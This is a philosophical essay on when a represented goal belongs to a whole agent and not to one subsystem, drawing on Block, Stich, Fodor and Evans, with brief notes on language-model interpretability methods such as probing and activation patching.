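# Global availability and integration as conditions for a represented goal to be the agent's own

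## When does a goal inside a system belong to the system?

Philosophers and cognitive scientists often explain what a person, animal or machine does by citing a goal, meaning an internal state that represents an outcome and steers processing toward it. That state may sit in one small part of the system and steer only that part, in which case it may not be a goal of the whole person, animal or machine. Two conditions for it to be the whole system's goal are that the rest of the system can use it and can change it.

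*On a Confusion About a Function of Consciousness* (Block, 1994) recounts the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield's observations of epileptic patients who had a seizure while walking, driving or playing the piano and carried on mechanically, apparently without consciousness. A driver who has such a seizure on her way home may keep to the road and make the familiar turns. On an ordinary evening, she can use the goal of getting home in many more ways. If the bridge is closed, she works out another route. She can phone to say when she will arrive, or stop for milk, and if she hears that her family has gone to her sister's, she gives up driving home.

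Penfield's cases don't show what guided the driver during the seizure. She might have relied on a chain of habits, with each landmark triggering the next turn and no internal state standing for home. If so, she had no represented goal at the time, because a represented goal is an internal state that stands for an outcome and steers processing toward it. But if some state did stand for home and correct her course, she had a represented goal that only the driving routine could use, which makes it a confined representation.

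### Availability and integration

An intention is more than a represented goal. In the philosopher Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), someone who intends to do something has settled on doing it, looks for means to do it and rules out conflicting plans. A goal can hardly play that role unless it is available to reasoning, so Bratman's account nearly makes such availability part of the definition of intention. A looser definition leaves open whether an intention must be available to reasoning. On that definition, an intention is a goal of the agent's own that the agent is set on pursuing, and a goal is the agent's own if an observer can correctly attribute it to the whole system and not only to a part.

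A consumer is any process that takes a representation as input and uses it. The driver's steering is a consumer of her representation of her destination, and on an ordinary evening her speech and planning are too. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) concludes from the philosophical literature that a representation's function depends on the subsystems that use it as well as on what caused it. A representation is globally available when many different consumers can use it, including reasoning, speech and the control of varied behavior. A state is integrated when it affects the system's other beliefs and goals and they can change it in turn.

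A goal can be globally available but only partly integrated. A woman with a checking compulsion wants to make sure that her front door is locked. She can say so, plan her morning around it and ask a neighbor to look. She has just checked the door herself and believes it is locked, but the goal is as strong as before. It is only partly integrated because it shapes her other plans but doesn't respond to the belief that should remove it.

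The reverse case is a man who avoids his brother without knowing that he does. He finds the train to his brother's town slow and expensive until he learns that his brother has moved abroad. His aim of avoiding his brother thus affects his beliefs, and a new belief can end it, but he could not state the aim or use it as a premise. Neither example fully separates integration from availability, because a state that interacts with many beliefs already has a fair number of consumers.

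### Two senses of "own"

People also call a goal their own when they endorse it. Harry Frankfurt made this sense famous in a 1971 essay on freedom of the will. His example is an addict who takes a drug because she craves it but wishes the craving did not move her. For Frankfurt, the desire she sides with is more truly hers, and she has withdrawn from the craving.

A goal can belong to a whole system whether or not the system endorses it. An addict can say that she wants the drug, borrow money for it, lie to her doctor about it and change her route to work when her dealer moves. Getting the drug is a goal of the whole person, and it would be strange to assign it to some routine inside her. Availability and integration concern only this kind of ownership, which does not require endorsement. A rat that cannot endorse or disown anything may still have goals of its own.

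### How language models work, in brief

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers that each add to it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes the list at each position as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, the list holds little more than the token's identity, and by the last it yields a score for every token that might come next. The model adds one of the likely tokens to the text and runs again.

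Activations are the numbers the model computes as it processes a particular text. Training fixes the model's weights, which are numbers that stay the same from one text to the next.

Researchers can perform a causal intervention by changing an activation partway through a run and observing how the output changes. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple example. While a model was answering a question about how many legs an animal has, Gurnee's team replaced the representation of an ant with that of a spider, and the answer changed from 6 to 8.

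### Five claims that are easy to confuse

A researcher who reports finding a goal inside a brain or a network may mean any of these:

1. An observer can decode the goal from an internal state.
2. The state causes some of the system's behavior.
3. Other processes could use the state.
4. Other processes do use it.
5. The system reports the goal.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions for representations in general. It distinguishes between carrying information, carrying useful information, carrying it in a usable format, and the information actually being used. For instance, the retina's signals contain the identity of the object in view, but the brain has to process them much further before anything can act on that identity.

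Decoding is the weakest of the five claims. Researchers usually decode with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the information may be left over from earlier processing and never used downstream. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends probes only as a source of hypotheses about which parts of a network matter causally.

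An experiment by Huang and Chang (2025) in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* shows the gap clearly. They trained a twelve-layer image network to count black shapes. The network splits a picture into patches, treats each patch as a token, and gives its answer from one extra summary token. They ran it on a picture with two shapes and again with one shape removed, then copied activations from one run into the other.

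In the middle layers, Huang and Chang copied the patch for the shape that both pictures shared. This changed the answer on the one-shape picture from 1 to 2, even though probes could recover the count only poorly from such patches. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from these patches with over 90 percent accuracy, but copying the patch didn't change the answer. Similarly, probes on the summary token passed 90 percent accuracy by the middle layers, but copying the token changed the answer only near the end. Huang and Chang found the same pattern across twenty pairs of pictures.

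The null results call for caution because background patches also carry the count in the final layers. Replacing a single patch leaves other copies in place, and the network might still use them. The experiment also concerns a count in a small image model, not a goal. Still, it shows that a good probe reading and a causal role can each occur without the other.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a comparable split. The method breaks a model's activations, taken just before it answers, into many features. It then ranks the features twice, by their weight in a probe and by how much a small change in each shifts the model between answering true and false. Changing the features that ranked high only by probe weight altered the probe's reading but not the model's behavior. A smaller group that ranked high both ways affected both the reading and the behavior, so those features are better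 candidates for something the model uses.

A goal's causal role in a system can be narrow. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property only if the system uses the information the pattern carries to perform a given task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying the criterion to a task makes it less general. The tie also matters for ownership, because a goal could fully meet Harding's condition for one task and be of no use in any other.

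Patients with blindsight are the standard human example of influence without wider use. Damage to the primary visual cortex leaves them with a blind area in the visual field. An experimenter shows a vertical line there and asks what the patient saw, and the patient says "nothing". Told to guess between vertical and horizontal, some patients guess reliably. The information drives the guess. But Block notes that the patient cannot use it as a premise until he has heard and believed his own answer, and he repeats the psychologist Tony Marcel's observation that a thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water in the blind area. (Block adds that the glass involves some poetic license, since these patients probably see shapes too poorly to pick one out.)

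A process that could use a goal may not be using it. The driver could say where she is going at any point in the evening, even if nobody asks. To test availability, an experimenter therefore has to create an occasion for using the goal, such as by asking about it, blocking the road or changing the task. Observing the system's normal behavior shows only which processes currently use the goal.

Reports can mislead in two ways. Someone may keep quiet about a goal she could easily state, and a system may give a fluent account of itself that has little to do with what happened inside it. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, mention earlier work in which a language model did a sum and then explained its method in a way that bore little relation to how it had reached the answer.

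### Access consciousness and the global workspace

Block calls availability "access consciousness". A state is access-conscious if its content is poised for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Poise is a kind of disposition, as Stoljar's *In Praise of Poise* explains, so the content need not be in use at the moment. Block gives speech the least weight of the three because he wants to allow access-conscious states in chimpanzees. He also treats access as a matter of degree. A blindsight patient who could prompt himself to guess, and so just knew what was there, would have better access than any real blindsight patient but worse than a sighted person.

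Global workspace theory describes a mechanism that could produce such availability. Baars (2005), in *Global workspace theory of consciousness*, traces the theory to "blackboard" programs by Allen Newell and co-workers, which combined separate sources of knowledge to work on problems that no single source could solve. According to the theory, many specialized processors in the brain work in parallel, and a workspace of limited capacity broadcasts selected information to all of them. Dehaene and Naccache locate the workspace in neurons with long-range connections. They hold that information enters it abruptly, about a quarter of a second after a stimulus, in a self-amplifying burst of activity that they call ignition.

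The two accounts disagree about felt experience. Block distinguishes it from access, while Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something is nothing more than having it enter the workspace. Researchers can use either account of availability to study who owns a goal without settling that dispute.

Broadcast does not guarantee integration. Butlin and colleagues make this point about J-space, the representations in a language model that, on average across contexts, dispose it to say particular words. These representations might form a single stream in which earlier contents govern what enters next, or they might be only a set, each made available by a separate mechanism and having little influence on the others. Butlin and colleagues see signs of a stream but do not think the evidence settles the question.

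### Four questions to ask of any goal

The two conditions come down to four questions that an observer can put to a rat, a patient or a language model alike.

1. Can the goal reach reasoning? The driver uses her destination as a premise when she works out a way around the closed bridge. Block borrows the phrase "inferentially promiscuous" for contents of this kind from Stephen Stich, who denied the property to subdoxastic states, the states that help to produce beliefs without being beliefs. Gareth Evans asked for something stricter with his generality constraint, on which a thinker must be able to recombine the parts of a thought into new thoughts.

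2. Can the goal reach speech? For a person or a language model this is often the easiest thing to test. A no counts for little in an animal that has no language, and a yes counts for little if the report would have come out the same without the goal.

3. Can the goal reach other behavior? Making the usual turns is one routine, however many turns it takes. Phoning ahead and stopping for milk are different activities, and the same destination shapes both.

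4. Can other information change the goal? News that her family is elsewhere should end the drive home. It matters which part changes, because a routine can be very sensitive to information about means, swerving around every pothole, while nothing the driver learns about the house has any effect on where the routine is heading.

A negative answer to any of these questions counts only if the goal was active at the time and the system had the relevant capacity and some reason to use the goal in the new way. For example, a driver alone in her car has no reason to mention her destination, so her silence doesn't show that she couldn't.

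## Grammar rules that speakers use but cannot state

English speakers can tell that "he" can refer to Bill in "The woman he married thinks Bill is a nice guy" but not in "He thinks Bill is a nice guy". Hardly anyone can say why. Word order doesn't explain the difference, because "he" comes before "Bill" in both sentences.

Skidelsky (2007), in *La distinción doxástico-subdoxástico*, uses this pair to illustrate an argument by the linguist Noam Chomsky. Chomsky holds that speakers' minds contain grammatical principles that the speakers are not, and could not become, conscious of. His main reason is that theories without such principles seem unable to explain as many facts about how people use and understand sentences. Speakers who try to state the principles usually get them wrong and don't recognize the right ones when a linguist spells them out.

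The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* notes that not everyone accepts that speakers know grammar rules they cannot state. But if Chomsky is right, something in the speaker represents a rule and uses it whenever she talks or listens, and she can do almost nothing else with it. A goal that only one routine can use is similarly limited. Philosophers have mostly asked whether the speaker believes the rule, and their answers offer a model for deciding whether such a goal is the agent's own.

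### Stich's two marks of belief

In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) considers a speaker who has never studied grammar but can consistently sort new sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical after seeing a few examples of each. She believes that a given sentence is grammatical, but she can't say how she came to believe it. Stich finds it plausible that some mechanism produced the belief by drawing on stored information about English grammar. He argues that she does not believe this information, and the states that store it are his main example of subdoxastic states.

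Such states lack two things that beliefs have, the first of which is access to consciousness. A normal, cooperative adult who believes something will generally say so when asked, and will be aware of the belief when she turns her attention to it. This can fail when something interferes, such as paralysis, a wish to mislead the questioner, or repression of the kind psychoanalysts describe. But people don't assent to the rules of their grammar even when nothing seems to be interfering.

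The other is inferential integration. Beliefs are "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that with suitable further beliefs almost any belief can help someone to infer almost any other. Stich's example concerns some grammatical rule r:

- A linguist believes r. She also believes that if r, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She concludes that Chomsky is seriously mistaken.
- A speaker merely stores r. She too believes that if r, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She concludes nothing about Chomsky.

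The speaker could even be a linguist who relies on r in every sentence she writes but publishes a paper arguing that English has no such rule.

Beliefs also have little power to produce subdoxastic states, as Stich shows with an example from depth perception. The psychologist Béla Julesz showed each of a subject's eyes a copy of the same random-dot pattern. When he shifted a section of one copy sideways, that section seemed to lie in front of or behind the rest. The only cue was binocular disparity, the small difference between the images in the two eyes.

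Suppose a state in the subject's visual system represents that one dot falls five seconds of arc nearer the nose in the left eye than in the right. That state can lead directly to beliefs about depth and perhaps a few other aspects of the scene. The subject could also come to believe that the dot is displaced from an experimenter's report or an instrument reading, and she could use that belief in reasoning about anything. But probably nothing she believes could put her visual system into that state. Stich's inferential integration therefore covers both how widely other processes can use a state and whether they can change it.

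One of the two marks can be present without the other. The psychologist Eckhard Hess showed men two nearly identical photographs of a girl, one of which he had retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men found her more attractive in the retouched one but could not say why. Some of them might have noticed the pupils if Hess had asked, so the information seems accessible.

Stich replies that the question would have given the men a new belief, whereas asking for someone's mother's maiden name brings out a belief the person already has. His evidence is that, before the question, a man who believed that the girl's earlobes were also larger in the retouched photograph would not have concluded that several of her features were larger. Inferential integration decides this case. The same caution applies to goals, because asking someone what she is trying to do may lead her to form the aim she reports.

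Stich's example is idealized in treating the rules of grammar as stored one by one, which he doubted. If the rules exist only in how the mechanism works, no state represents the rule r, and the speaker has nothing to believe or disbelieve. Skidelsky answers a related worry by pointing out that any such mechanism still needs representations to work on. Other linguistic knowledge may be much less isolated. Natalia Waights Hickman argues that speakers have rationally accessible knowledge of facts and principles about meaning.

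### Does a person believe whatever she infers from?

An argument in Gilbert Harman's *Thought* (1973) would eliminate Stich's distinction. People judge distance from cues such as overlapping surfaces and changes in texture, and Harman describes this as inference. The inference begins before things look any particular way to the perceiver, so its premises can't be beliefs about how things look. Harman traces them back to the stimulation of the retina. The perceiver uses these stimulations as people use beliefs in inference, and Harman takes this as some reason to say that the perceiver believes them. By the same reasoning, a speaker believes the rules she uses to understand a sentence.

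Stich accepts much of this. He says that whether early vision works like ordinary reasoning is an empirical question, and that the computer models of his day made it plausible that it does. He rejects only the assumption that inference is confined to beliefs. If the visual system draws inferences from retinal stimulation, then some inferences start from states that are not beliefs.

The dispute is about a difference between kinds of states, not just about the word "belief". If philosophers stretched the word to cover retinal stimulation, they would need a new one for the states that people can report and combine freely, because those states would still behave differently. Stich also asks what the perceiver is supposed to believe. Most people know nothing about their retinas, so Harman will not say that they believe their retinas are being stimulated in some particular way. He suggests that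 the content may be impossible to put into words. Stich replies that an observer can state it easily, and that the difficulty arises only when someone adds that the perceiver believes it.

Stich has the stronger argument, and his reply works for goals too. The counterpart of Harman's view is that any outcome some process in a person steers toward is her own goal. Every time such a process succeeded, it would reveal something she wants. It seems better to say that steering, like inference, can happen in a part of someone without the goal being hers.

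### What gets in and what gets out

*The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1983) describes a kind of mechanism, the module, that would leave information isolated in this way. A module has, to some interesting degree, a cluster of features such as handling only one kind of subject matter and working fast. Fodor thinks that perception and language depend on modules but reasoning and forming beliefs do not.

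Two of the features concern the flow of information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains them as restrictions in opposite directions:

- Informational encapsulation limits what gets in. The process can't draw on information held elsewhere in the system. Fodor calls this perhaps the most important aspect of modularity.
- Limited central access limits what gets out. The rest of the system can't draw on the representations that the process computes on its way to its output.

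On Fodor's account, the process that works out the structure of a spoken sentence uses only the sounds and a stored grammar. It is encapsulated, meaning that it cannot use anything else the listener knows. The listener also has limited access to the process, in that she becomes aware of what the sentence means but not of the many representations of its sounds and structure that led to the meaning.

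Fodor's favorite evidence for encapsulation is the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two lines of the same length have arrowheads at their ends, pointing inward on one line and outward on the other. The lines look unequal even after the viewer has measured them with a ruler. Her knowledge that they are equal doesn't reach the process that makes them look unequal. But the result of that process is as available to her as anything else in her mind. She can say that one line looks longer, draw the figure for a friend and bet that he will be fooled. Only the steps by which her visual system reached the result are hidden from her.

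The Müller-Lyer illusion does not affect everyone equally. McCauley and Henrich (2006), in *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion, Theory-Neutral Observation, and the Diachronic Penetrability*, discuss a 1966 cross-cultural study in which Western adults were generally more susceptible than others and hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari were almost immune. They conclude that years of experience shape how people see the figure, probably during a critical period of childhood. They grant that this doesn't show that a belief can change how the lines look while someone is looking at them.

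Speech is a harder case for Fodor. When the first sound of the second word is missing from "The *eel is on the axle", listeners hear "wheel", but if the sentence ends in "orange", they hear "peel". This suggests speech perception uses the wider context. Clarke (2020), in *Cognitive penetration and informational encapsulation*, reports that many researchers now reject Fodor's view of perception, though he argues that thought can influence perception without necessarily conflicting with encapsulation. Which processes are modules is still in dispute, but the distinction between the information a process can use and the information it makes available to the rest of the mind doesn't depend on the answer.

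A goal must be widely accessible within the agent to be the agent's own. In a fever, on the textbook account, the part of the brain that controls body temperature raises its target from about 37 degrees to perhaps 39, and the patient shivers until she reaches it. If some state represents the target, it is a represented goal, but she can't state it or plan with it. She also feels cold and wants to warm up. Knowing that a thermometer reads 38 doesn't stop her feeling cold, so the process that produces the feeling is encapsulated, at least from that knowledge. Warming up is still her own goal, since she asks for a blanket, shuts the window, and weighs the wish against her doctor's advice to stay uncovered.

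A goal attributed to a whole person should help predict what she says and does. A friend who knows that the patient wants to warm up can predict what she will say, what she will reach for and which room she will choose. If he took the target of 39 degrees to be her goal, he would wrongly expect her to be pleased when the thermometer reached it and to take a hot bath if it stalled at 38. The target explains her shivering and the other things her temperature control does, so it is enough to attribute it to that system.

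Encapsulation matters less. Once a goal is available to reasoning, the patient can weigh it against her other goals and decide not to act on it, even though she can't stop wanting to be warm. Information from elsewhere then affects what the goal leads to, whether or not it changes the goal itself. Likewise, the woman with the checking compulsion can't get rid of her goal, but it is still more plausible to attribute it to her than to a routine inside her.

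Removing encapsulation without giving access would not help make a represented goal the agent's own. Suppose a person's temperature control could draw on her belief that she was about to go out into the snow, and made her shiver in advance. The process would now receive more information, but its target would still serve only to regulate her temperature.

### Carrying the argument from beliefs to goals

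A belief is promiscuous because it can combine with almost any other belief to support a conclusion. The counterpart for a goal is that it can combine with any means-end belief (a belief that doing something would help bring about the goal) and compete with any of the agent's other goals.

As Skidelsky explains, Evans and later Martin Davies held that beliefs, unlike subdoxastic states, can combine with desires to give someone reasons for action. The premises of this practical reasoning are a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. If the belief has to be available for the reasoning to work, it would be odd if the desire did not have to be available too.

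Stich's example also works with a goal in place of the rule. Suppose the mechanism that builds a woman's sentences represents the goal of making each verb agree with its subject. She reads that people make fewer agreement errors in short sentences. If she herself wants to write correctly, this gives her a reason to shorten her sentences. If the only such goal is in the mechanism, the finding gives her no reason to do anything, although the mechanism still corrects her verbs. She may have both goals, just as a linguist may both store a rule and believe it.

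The two goals also differ in how they compete with her other goals. Her own wish to write correctly may lose to her wish to catch a train, in which case she sends the letter without rereading it. The mechanism's goal plays no part in that choice. This fits the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of modules, on which a modular process runs whether or not the organism wants it to. For example, a passenger who would rather not follow the conversation behind her still hears it as words rather than noise.

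The parallel is imperfect because means-end reasoning is looser than deduction. Someone who believes r, and that if r then Chomsky is mistaken, has to accept the conclusion or give up one of the premises. But someone who wants to get to Lyon and believes that a taxi would take her there can consistently ignore the taxi if the train is cheaper. Her ignoring the taxi therefore shows very little about whether her goal can combine with her belief about taxis. To find that out, an observer would have to see what she does when the trains aren't running.

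Goals also spread less widely than beliefs. If someone believes that a dentist will pull her tooth tomorrow, and that this will hurt, she can conclude that she'll be in pain tomorrow. But wanting the tooth out doesn't make her want the pain. A goal spreads to the means of achieving it but not to its side effects, so a goal isn't isolated just because it fails to spread to a side effect.

Competition should count as evidence that a goal is the agent's only if the winner depends on what the agent stands to gain or lose, so that news about the stakes can change the result. Some competition involves no weighing, as when a sneeze stops a singer in the middle of a note because sneezing and singing need the same muscles. Conflict between goals also differs from conflict between beliefs. A person who notices that two beliefs contradict each other has reason to drop one, since both can't be true,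 but can keep two conflicting goals by putting one off until next week.

These differences make the test less direct for goals than for beliefs, but the contrast Stich drew still applies. A goal is as isolated as a stored rule of grammar if it combines with no means outside a single task and never gives way to another goal, however high the stakes.

### Critics of a sharp boundary

In a 1989 paper on tacit knowledge that Skidelsky examines at length, Davies agrees that beliefs differ importantly from subdoxastic states, but he doubts that consciousness distinguishes them, because people seem to have unconscious beliefs. A defender of this criterion could reply that some mechanism blocks these beliefs from consciousness. But she might then have to say the same of grammatical rules, which would make them beliefs too.

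Davies also imagines a subdoxastic state that regularly causes a conscious sensation, such as a twinge. The twinge would not make the state a belief. Likewise, a confined goal might make someone itch whenever it was active, but she still could not use it in making plans.

Another of his examples is modus ponens, the rule for inferring "q" from "p" and "if p then q". Many people reason by this rule without being able to state it, yet it governs their beliefs and hardly seems to belong with the hidden workings of vision. Skidelsky answers that the distinction applies to states, not to the procedures that operate on them. This answer is also useful for thinking about goals. Someone may lean toward the easier option in everything she does, from cooking to choosing a career, without any state that represents ease as an outcome to bring about. The tendency is then part of how she chooses and isn't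 one of her goals, despite its wide influence.

Davies accepts inferential integration but thinks it depends on concepts. A belief consists of concepts that the thinker can recombine, as Evans's generality constraint requires, whereas a person's visual system can represent binocular disparity even if she has no concept of it. This also applies to goals in one respect, since nobody can work out how to bring about an outcome she can't conceive of.

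But having the concepts isn't enough. A doctor with a fever can think about a temperature of 39 degrees and may know that her brain is aiming for it, yet the target is still not her goal. Davies could reply that her concepts play no part in the state that makes her shiver. This reply comes close to repeating that the state is cut off from her thinking, which the appeal to concepts was supposed to explain. Skidelsky also denies, for different reasons, that concepts supply a principled boundary.

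The philosopher Mark Richard attacked inferential integration in 1994, and Skidelsky presents his counterexamples with some sympathy. Someone believes that if Twain is asleep there will be trouble, and that Clemens is asleep. If she doesn't know that Twain was Clemens, she won't infer that there will be trouble. Both states are plainly beliefs, but they fail to combine because they represent the same man in different ways. Stich's stored rule might fail to combine with the belief about Chomsky for a similar reason.

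The same thing happens with goals. A woman who wants to meet Twain hears that Clemens is in the hotel bar, and she stays in her room. When the porter tells her that Clemens is Twain, she goes downstairs. The goal she already had now combines with her belief about where Clemens is. Telling a speaker that her mind stores r has a different effect. She can now draw the conclusion about Chomsky, but she draws it from a new belief about English, and the stored rule still plays no part in her reasoning. If her dialect changed over the years and she stopped using r, that belief would stay the same until she noticed.

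Richard also points out that a subdoxastic state can affect almost any belief indirectly. A stored rule helps a listener understand a sentence, and she may infer anything from what she has understood. If every causal path counts as an inference, stored rules are as inferentially promiscuous as beliefs. The natural reply is that the rule contributes to her later conclusions only through her belief about what the speaker said. A confined goal can have varied effects in the same way. A patient's shivering may wake her, make her late for work and lead her to cancel a meeting, but the temperature target is not a premise in her decision to cancel.

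Even so, this reply doesn't answer one of Richard's cases. He imagines a mind containing a state to the effect that if someone utters a sentence with a certain structure, then Finland has invaded Canada. Hearing such a sentence causes this mind to believe that Finland has invaded Canada. The listener's representation of the sentence's structure would then serve as a premise for a belief about world affairs. As far as anyone knows, human minds don't work like this, but nothing about grammatical representations makes it impossible. Their isolation depends on how they are connected to the rest of the mind. If that is also true of goals, a goal that belongs only to part of an agent could become the agent's own through new connections, with no change in what it represents.

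Stich suspected that it was no accident that access to consciousness and inferential integration go together, but he had no explanation. A global workspace would provide one, because its broadcasts reach speech and reasoning together. A later essay with the same title as Stich's, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes an imaginary case in which the two separate. Someone is disposed to judge that a certain syntactic principle is true, and she believes that if it is true then Chomsky is mistaken, but she is not disposed to infer that he is mistaken. A goal could likewise be available to a person's speech but not to her planning, so that she named it whenever someone asked but never took a step that it called for.

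Ordinary people fall well short of Stich's standard even for what they sincerely say, and some philosophers explain this by dividing the mind into fragments. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that the states people put into words are less sophisticated than they seem, that the states behind their nonverbal behavior are more sophisticated than they seem, and that both are equally good candidates for belief. A man may say for years that he intends to write a novel, yet fill each free evening as soon as it appears, accept invitations he doesn't enjoy, and change the subject when friends mention the book. His aim of avoiding the novel may then be better connected to the rest of his life than his aim of writing it.

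## Evans's rat and the generality constraint

A rat that gets sick after eating a food will avoid it from then on. A person who believes the food is poisonous will usually avoid it too. Gareth Evans compared the two in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981) to explain why a speaker's unconscious grasp of the rules of her language isn't a belief. Like Stich, he thought that these rules guide speaking and understanding but that the speaker cannot use them for anything else.

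Evans grants that the rat's state resembles the person's belief in how it arises and in what it does. Getting sick after a meal might well lead a rational person to believe that the food was poisonous, and she would then avoid it, as the rat does. But the rat can act on its state only by not eating. The person might also stop someone else from eating the food, give it to an enemy, or kill herself with it. If she believes that small doses of a poison make people immune to it, she might eat a little every day.

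In two of these examples she eats the food because she believes it is poisonous. What this belief leads her to do depends on what she wants and what else she believes, and Evans describes the belief as "at the service of many distinct projects". He adds that other beliefs also give her many ways to find out that a food is poisonous, such as reading a label, or seeing a neighbor fall ill and remembering what he had for lunch.

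Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, imagines a rat that moves some of the food to where an aggressor usually feeds, keeps its young from eating any, and slips some into an experimenter's teacup. Explaining this rat's actions by its beliefs would start to be worthwhile. But Wright argues that saying Evans's rat believes the food is poisonous adds nothing to saying that the food made the rat sick and the rat now avoids it. Evans cites no experiments to show that real rats are so limited. His contrast is about what having a belief involves, and it would stand even if rats turned out to be more flexible.

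The philosopher John Campbell objected that some ordinary knowledge, such as knowledge of the plot of *Bleak House*, serves few projects. Wright replies that it serves many in the relevant sense, because what it leads someone to do varies with her other beliefs and desires. A reader might tell a friend how the novel ends, or keep quiet to avoid spoiling it. People also don't have to act on a belief at every opportunity. Evans points out that someone who wants to kill an enemy, and has no other way to do it, may fail to use poison she knows about because she didn't think of it.

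### Does an intention vary as much as a belief?

Wright rejects the suggestion that the intention to avoid a food is closer to the rat's state. The suggestion has some appeal because the obvious way to act on the intention is not to eat the food. Not eating the food does carry out the intention, but someone who has it may also try and fail, and she may do anything she believes will help. For example, a woman who intends to avoid peanuts reads labels, questions a waiter and throws out a jar. If the waiter wrongly tells her that the peanuts are in the soup and not in the bread, she refuses the soup and eats the bread.

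Wright thinks misguided attempts like this one distinguish an intention from a mere disposition. Mistakes alone can't be enough, though, because a rat may also make one by refusing a harmless food that smells like the one that made it sick. The woman's mistake came from what the waiter told her, and she would switch to the soup if he corrected himself. Wright's other mark of intention is adaptability, the agent's ability to think of several ways to succeed and change course accordingly.

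### Why thoughts have parts

Evans argues that a state with so many uses must be built from parts that also occur in other states. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Someone who believes something is typically sensitive to what would support it and to what follows from it. Evans counts plans for action among the things that follow.
2. No principle of inference applies to just one set of propositions. If a woman can infer from "the soup is poisonous" that the soup will harm whoever eats it, she can make the same inference about the bread.
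3. Her grasp of what follows from the belief about the soup therefore depends, at least in part, on a general capacity that she would also use in thinking about the bread.
4. This general capacity is what philosophers call having a concept, in this case the concept of poison.

A tiny language from earlier in the same paper shows what it would mean for states to share parts. The language has ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. One speaker has learned each sentence separately and has 100 unconnected states, one per sentence. Another has twenty states, one per word, and uses two of them to understand each sentence. Both understand all 100 sentences, so a quiz on those sentences would not reveal the difference between them.

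Evans suggests two tests that would tell the speakers apart. The first is to teach both speakers a new name by using it in two sentences. The speaker with a state for each word should then understand the name in combination with every predicate she already knows. There is no reason to expect the other speaker, who has 100 separate states, one for each sentence, to understand more than the two sentences she was taught. The second test is to see what each speaker loses when she forgets something. If the speaker with a state for each word forgets a name, she loses all ten sentences that contain it, while the other speaker could lose one of them and keep the rest. The same tests could show whether a system has a separate goal for each situation it has met or builds its goals from shared parts.

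### The constraint

Evans gave the idea its best-known form in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), and Clapp and Duhau examine his wording closely in *Varieties of the generality constraint*. Evans writes that if someone can correctly be credited with the thought that a is F, then he must have "the conceptual resources for entertaining the thought that a is G" for every property G of which he has a conception. This sentence varies only the predicate, but in a footnote Evans also varies the subject, placing the thought that a is F where two series meet. One series runs a is F, b is F, c is F, and the other runs a is F, a is G, a is H.

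With three subjects and three predicates, the two series form the first column and the first row of a grid:

| | is poisonous | is cold | is on the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The soup** | The soup is poisonous | The soup is cold | The soup is on the table |
| **The bread** | The bread is poisonous | The bread is cold | The bread is on the table |
| **The milk** | The milk is poisonous | The milk is cold | The milk is on the table |

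Under the generality constraint, a woman who can think that the soup is poisonous, and who can also think about bread, milk, coldness and being on the table, must be able to think that the soup is cold, that the soup is on the table, that the bread is poisonous and that the milk is poisonous. Applying the constraint again to those thoughts gives the remaining combinations, such as the thought that the milk is cold. She only has to be able to wonder whether these things are true. She doesn't have to believe them or ever have considered them.

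The 1981 paper already contains part of this requirement. Evans says there that we should not explain a person's actions by his belief that he is in pain unless he can also suppose that someone else is in pain.

### Applying the constraint to goals

Suppose a warehouse robot has the goal of moving the box onto the square. If this goal has the structure that Evans finds in thoughts, one part of it stands for the box, another for the square and another for the relation of being on something. If the robot can also represent a crate and a shelf, it should be able to have the goal of moving the crate onto the square, the box onto the shelf or the crate onto the shelf. A robot that can only have the goal of moving the box onto the square might be guided by a state with no part that stands for the box.

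The same content should also be able to occur in states other than goals. The robot should be able to believe that the box is on the square, doubt it, or fear that the box will be there when a truck needs the space. This requirement goes beyond the generality constraint, which concerns what someone can think about, not whether she believes it, wants it or fears it. But it fits Evans's view that judging something is having a thought in a "believing mode", since the same thought could then occur in other modes.

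Belief is the most important of these for a goal. The robot can stop at the right moment only if it can tell that the box is on the square and represents this in a way that matches the goal. Carruthers's *Invertebrate Minds* gives a similar reason for thinking that beliefs and desires have parts. Someone who has just put in new plants may decide not to water them because he believes it will rain here today. If he believes instead that it will rain there today, or here next week, he will probably decide differently. His decision depends on the parts of the belief and how they fit what he wants. Doubt and fear seem less essential, because an animal could pursue a goal without being able to doubt anything.

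### Parts and consumers

The generality constraint concerns a goal's content, that is, what the goal represents and which parts it is made of, while global availability concerns the goal's consumers, the processes that can use it. A goal can meet either condition without meeting the other.

A heating controller may have one setting for the room and another for the temperature, so that it can aim for 18 or 21 degrees in either the bedroom or the kitchen. Its goals recombine perfectly, but they control only the boiler. Fodor's module for spoken sentences is a more impressive example. It can combine a vast number of phrases, but the listener has only limited access to its representations.

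The opposite case would be a household robot with a single signal that represents the goal of a charged battery. When the signal is on, the robot heads for its charging dock, announces that it needs power and puts off vacuuming. Many processes use the signal, but no part of it stands for the battery or for charging, so the robot has no part it can reuse to form the goal of charging a lamp.

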